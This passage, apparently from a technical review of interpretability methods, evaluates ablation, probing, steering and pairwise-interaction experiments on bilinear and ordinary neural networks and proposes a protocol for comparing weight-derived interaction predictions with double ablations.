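Oozeer and colleagues tested sufficiency in their maze-solving agent, which plays a mouse looking for cheese. After its convolutions, the agent has a bilinear layer and a linear map to one logit per action. Each action's interaction matrix combines many hidden units and has many sizeable eigenvalues, one much larger than the others. When the researchers kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent still solved nearly 100% of the mazes. The test could have failed, because the many discarded terms might have mattered.

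The success rate is a lenient measure, though. The agent had up to 200 steps to finish a maze, and Oozeer and colleagues don't report how often random moves would succeed within that limit. Their ablations used 20 mazes, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of 86%.

Another of their results follows from algebra alone. They found that keeping the top two eigenfilters (eigenvectors over image patches) for each output channel of the convolutions was enough to restore full performance. Each channel's matrix has rank at most two, so keeping two eigenfilters keeps the entire matrix and leaves the agent unchanged. The experiment confirms that the code works but provides no information about the agent.

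Keeping only one eigenfilter per channel changes what the model computes, because it discards one of the two squares that make up the channel's output. The agent then made some wrong moves and took longer. The paper also states that the agent fails with one eigenfilter per channel, but "one" is presumably a mistake for "zero", because that sentence describes removing all the convolutions.

### Removing parts of the model

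When Oozeer and colleagues removed the whole final convolution, the agent still found the cheese in the mazes, although it needed more steps. A skip connection runs past this convolution, so information from earlier layers still reached the rest of the network.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers on a layer's activations, to detect whether there was cheese at one particular position. The dataset had 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks (a convolution plus its skip connection) scored at least 99.88% on F1, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses. To find out how the network computes the information a probe uses, they split the probe into components, took the largest as an output direction, and found the preceding convolution's eigenfilters for that direction. The top positive eigenfilter responded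 most strongly at the cheese, and the top negative one reduced the response elsewhere.

Oozeer and colleagues say in their introduction that their preliminary results demonstrate the causal relevance of the probes. They ablated the action eigenvectors, individual channels and the convolutions as a whole, but no ablation removed the channels that the probe reads or the eigenfilters that write to them. The evidence for the cheese detector is therefore correlational, consisting of the probe's accuracy and pictures of activations.

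The convolution that the researchers decomposed may not be where the agent detects the cheese. Probes on the convolutions' own outputs, before the skip connection adds the block's input, scored between 0% and 69%, while a classifier that always answers "cheese" scores 67% on a balanced dataset. Much of the information about the cheese may therefore travel along the skip connections. A direct test would remove the eigenfilters that write to the probe and measure whether the mouse still heads for the cheese. Removing equally strong eigenfilters that write elsewhere would serve as a control.

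Belrose and Rigg started from the linear approximant of an ordinary ReLU network, which has one coefficient for each combination of the 784 pixels and ten digits. A singular value decomposition of these coefficients gives ten patterns of pixels, ranked by how strongly they affect the approximant's output. Belrose and Rigg projected the top patterns out of every test image. With four patterns removed, the ReLU network's accuracy was below 50%. With all ten removed, it was close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

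Removing all ten patterns makes the linear approximant give every image the same output, so its accuracy had to fall to chance. The ReLU network's accuracy also fell, which was not inevitable and shows that the network relies heavily on ten of its 784 input dimensions. But the patterns come from the linear coefficients, so the experiment tests the linear part of the approximation, not the pairwise interactions. It doesn't isolate linear effects either, because projecting out a pattern also removes every product that involves it, so some of the drop may come from lost interactions.

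In their conclusion, Belrose and Rigg mention adversarial examples built from quadratic as well as linear features, but the attack they describe uses only the linear ones. They report no control that removed other directions. Removing ten random directions would be a weak control, because they would account for little of the variation between images. Removing ten directions with as much variance as the removed patterns would be more convincing.

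The best evidence that an interaction can be removed separately comes from an artificial task. Nema and colleagues divided the input into three blocks, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and trained networks to output

*x*₁ᵀ*Ax*₂ + *x*₂ᵀ*Bx*₃,

where *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. Both interactions use *x*₂, so a network could easily learn units that mix them. The researchers ranked the hidden units by their contribution to the first interaction and removed them in that order. In the bilinear network, they could remove nearly all of the first interaction and keep more than 90% of the second. In a ReLU network with the same number of parameters, the two declined together.

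The weights explain the difference, since each active bilinear unit had specialised in *x*₁ and *x*₂ or in *x*₂ and *x*₃, while most ReLU units took input from all three blocks. However, the task favours the bilinear network, which can represent the target exactly. In a related experiment, the ReLU network had learned the target at only about half the correct strength before the researchers tried to remove anything, so part of its poor performance came from not learning the task well. Nema and colleagues don't claim that the same separation will appear in models of language or images.

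The size of an interaction matrix might at least indicate which outputs matter. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, tested this in 22 language and genomic models with gated layers. They computed the matrix for single entries of an MLP's output vector, leaving out the activation function and not symmetrising the matrix. In each model they chose one entry with unusually large activations and stopped the MLP from writing to it.

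The change in the model's loss after ablation ranged from −0.8% to +699%. This change had almost no correlation (0.07) with how far one direction dominated the matrix. Its correlation with the matrix's size was 0.44 across all 22 models, but −0.04 among the ten that generate text. As a control, the researchers ablated the five other entries with the largest matrices in the same layer, which increased the loss by a median of only 0.11%.

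This test shows that a large matrix does not guarantee a large effect, because the effect depends on what later layers do with the entry, which the matrix leaves out. The test isn't a fair trial of the whole method, because its matrices ignore the activation function and entries of the activation vector are not features.

### Steering with masks computed from the weights

Steering tests whether a direction can control the output. Pearce and colleagues built masks, patterns of pixel values that they could add to any image, from the weights of a digit classifier without training anything or running the network. Adding an eigenvector's own pattern would excite other eigenvectors that overlap with it. They therefore took the top ten positive eigenvectors and used a pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse, to find a mask *m*ᵢ for each eigenvector *v*ᵢ such that

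*v*ᵢ·*m*ᵢ = 1 and *v*ⱼ·*m*ᵢ = 0 for the other nine.

Adding *s* copies of the mask to an image *x* changes the eigenvector's term from λᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*x*)² to λᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*x* + *s*)² and leaves the other nine terms the same. The term changes by λᵢ(2*s*(*v*ᵢ·*x*) + *s*²). If *v*ᵢ·*x* is negative, a weak mask lowers the term, but a strong enough mask raises it.

Pearce and colleagues made masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3. The masks, which don't look like a 3, lowered accuracy and made the network predict "3" considerably more often than copies with randomly shuffled pixels did. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the output in the expected direction.

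The control keeps the mask's pixel values but destroys its spatial pattern, so it looks like random noise, which the researchers had trained this network to ignore. A mask for a different digit would be a stricter control, because it would have a similar structure but should push the network towards another answer.

In a second network, trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues applied masks only to pixels near the border that are on in fewer than 1% of images. The eigenvectors had shown that the network was overfitting to these pixels, and the masks changed its output. So a direction can control the output even if it plays almost no part in ordinary predictions.

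Dooms and Gauderis list steering and causal interventions with bilinear autoencoders as future work. The query-key experiments described earlier come closest to a steering test of feature pairs in a language model, but they concern attention rather than MLPs.

### What happens when researchers remove two parts together

Several studies have measured joint effects in ordinary language models, usually for large components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small on a task that requires completing a year with a larger number. Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated pairs of output entries in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, and in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. The table compares the damage from removing each member of a pair alone with the damage from removing both.

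| Parts removed | Measure | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLPs 1 and 2 | Drop in logit difference | 0.374 | 0.517 | 0.891 | 1.107 |
| DNABERT-2, entries 264 and 294 | Rise in loss | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 2.040 |
| SmolLM2, entries 227 and 161 | Rise in loss (%) | 698.9 | 287.2 | 986.1 | 866.6 |
| SmolLM2, entries 161 and 749 | Rise in loss (%) | 287.2 | 2.2 | 289.4 | 2.1 |

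In the first two rows, the joint damage exceeds the sum, as it would if each part could substitute for the other. The last row is the strangest, because removing entry 161 ruins the model but removing entry 749 as well almost completely repairs it. Tzanakakis and colleagues suspected a bug, so they wrote a second version of the experiment. It gave the same values, and they don't offer a mechanism.

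In both models, the two entries belong to the same MLP's output. The MLP writes to each entry separately and the entries interact only in later layers, so an interaction matrix for either entry cannot contain their interaction. This is the problem of later layers described in the previous section. Here, the interaction changes the loss by a factor of almost four.

Only some sets of components have large joint effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies the GPT-2 small circuit that works out which of two people receives something. The model's preference for the right name is normally 2.57. Removing the three main heads lowers it by only 0.28, because backup heads take over. Removing all 11 main and backup heads together lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum.

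It can be hard to interpret whether a joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites a companion study that removed 20 pairs of sparse autoencoder features from a model of gene activity. For every pair, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. The paper treats this as redundancy, but an AND gate would produce the same pattern, because removing either input switches it off and removing the second has no further effect. If either feature were sufficient alone, we would expect removing one to have little effect and removing both to have a large one, making the joint effect larger than the sum.

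### Keeping random subsets of features

Testing pairs of features one at a time shows that interactions exist, but not how much of a model's behaviour depends on them. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) estimated this dependence for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, using six tasks that included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact.

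In one experiment, researchers took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position for each prompt. They kept a random subset, including each feature with probability ½, and subtracted the others from the activation vector. Everything else in the vector, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error, stayed the same. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, such as the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted a formula to 256 of the results and tested it on the other 128.

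To separate the orders of interaction, let *u*ᵢ be 1 if the subset includes feature *i* and −1 if it doesn't. Any response can then be written as

*c*₀ + Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + Σ_{*i*<*j*} *c*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ + products of three or more.

Each feature is present or absent independently of the others, so the terms are uncorrelated and the variance of the response is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding *c*₀. This sum divides the variance among single features, pairs and larger groups. The coefficient *c*ᵢⱼ is a quarter of the pair's mixed second difference, averaged over all settings of the other 14 features.

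In the 18 combinations of model and task, the median share that single features failed to explain ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. In most combinations, pairs accounted for more than 60% of this remainder. Adding pairs also improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 cases, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Because the pairwise formula's 120 extra coefficients could have improved the fit by themselves, Ma and colleagues ran a control that replaced the pairs with 120 randomly chosen products of three features, and the predictions were worse in every case.

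These shares make interactions look less important than they are. An AND gate with both features initially on equals ¼ + ¼*u*₁ + ¼*u*₂ + ¼*u*₁*u*₂, so single features account for two thirds of the variance even though neither does anything without the other. The distortion can grow with more features. If the response is the equally weighted sum of all 120 pairwise products of 16 features, with no individual effects, single features account for 97% of the variance and pairs for only 3%. A response made entirely of pairs can therefore leave only a few percent of the variance unexplained by single features.

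The shares also depend strongly on the layer. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 8B on a task that compares two numbers. I calculated the shares from medians over prompts, so they are approximate.

| Layer | Single features | Pairs | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.7% | 22.2% | 10.1% |
| 16 | 87.0% | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| 21 | 94.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 78.5% | 16.9% | 4.6% |

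The values in the last column are probably too high, because they include errors from fitting 137 coefficients to 256 measurements. But pairs don't always account for most of the variance that individual features don't explain. On the same task at layer 17 of Gemma-3 4B, pairs accounted for about 5% of the variance and larger groups for 9%, so an explanation limited to pairs would miss more than half of the variance due to interactions.

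The choice of features also matters. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 other vectors that span the same space and have the same sum. In all 18 comparisons, the learned features left less for interactions to explain than the replacements did. For verb agreement in Mistral, the remainder was 2.2% with the learned features and 12.0% with the replacements. This favours dictionaries, since arbitrary directions in the same space would need longer lists of interactions.

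Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 steering directions that an earlier study had selected to improve Llama's answers on a difficult multiple-choice exam. Single effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise effects reduced this to 39%. Part of the interaction may come from measuring accuracy, which changes only when a different answer overtakes the leading one. Including pairwise effects raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry questions but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 for law.

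Ma and colleagues fitted all of these pair terms to measured responses rather than deriving them from a model's weights, and the interactions could arise anywhere between the chosen layer and the output. The results show that pairs are useful for predicting what a language model does, but they don't test whether interaction matrices identify the right pairs.

A fitted pair term also differs from a double ablation. The ablation removes two features and keeps the other 14, which is one of the 65,536 subsets, whereas the fitted term averages over all of them. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes an interaction between two groups of attention heads that was clear when both groups were completely absent but added little to predictions across random subsets, which rarely came close to removing both groups entirely.

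### Comparing predicted pairs with double ablations

The most direct test of an interaction matrix would be to compute a pair's contribution from the weights and compare it with the effect measured when both features are ablated. No published study appears to have done this for feature pairs in a language model's MLP, though several come close.

- Khemais derived a formula for interactions through normalisation and measured the joint effect of removing an attention head and an MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But the formula covers two parts of the same transformer block, and the measured pairs were in different blocks.
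- *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) measures how pairs of units derived from the weights interact across the activation function of one GPT-2 layer. These are measurements of interactions, not predictions to compare with an ablation of the whole model.
- *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how much two learned features interfere at each neuron of an ordinary MLP, which could supply the predictions for such a test.

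The six-layer story model of Pearce and colleagues would be a good first model to experiment on, because it has bilinear layers, trained dictionaries and a circuit to test.

1. Choose an output direction, such as the difference between the logits of "good" and "bad". On prompts where both features of a pair are active, select pairs with predicted contributions ranging from strongly negative through zero to strongly positive. Do this before looking at any ablation results.
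2. Compute each prediction, 2*Q*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ, holding the normalisation factors at their original values.
3. Run the model with both features present, with each one removed, and with both removed. Subtract the features only from the copy of the vector that the MLP reads, so that the skip connection still carries them.
4. Calculate the mixed second difference at the MLP's output. In a bilinear layer it must equal the prediction apart from rounding, so any larger mismatch is a bug.
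5. Calculate it again for the final logits, with the later layers and normalisation running as usual.
6. Compare predictions and measurements across all pairs, looking at the sign, the correlation and the slope.

The fifth step is the real test for a bilinear model. Suppose a pair has an interaction weight of 0.1 and activations of 3 and 2, so its predicted contribution is 1.2. If the four logit differences are 5.0, 4.1, 4.3 and 4.0, the measured interaction is 5.0 − 4.1 − 4.3 + 4.0 = 0.6. The predicted sign is right, but the later layers cancelled half the effect. For a quadratic approximant of an ordinary MLP, the fourth step is also informative because it tests whether the approximation captures the interaction.

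The most important control is a set of pairs with interaction weights near zero, matched to the other pairs in activations and single-feature effects. Without it, we might attribute to the matrix interactions that any two strong features would produce in later layers. A second control replaces the features with random directions of the same length. The algebra also applies to random directions, so if predictions for them are equally accurate, the experiment supports the matrix but gives no reason to prefer the dictionary's features. Repeating the runs with a different baseline and batch size would show how much the results depend on the baseline and on rounding.

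Testing a hundred pairs with no features in common takes only 301 runs per prompt: one with every feature in place, 200 with one feature removed and 100 with two removed. If the measured interactions follow the predictions with a slope near one, the later layers mostly pass the MLP's interactions on to the output. A consistent slope below one would mean that the later layers dampen the interactions, though the matrix could still rank the pairs correctly. If the matched pairs with near-zero weights interact just as strongly as the others, the matrix describes the layer correctly but predicts the model's behaviour poorly.
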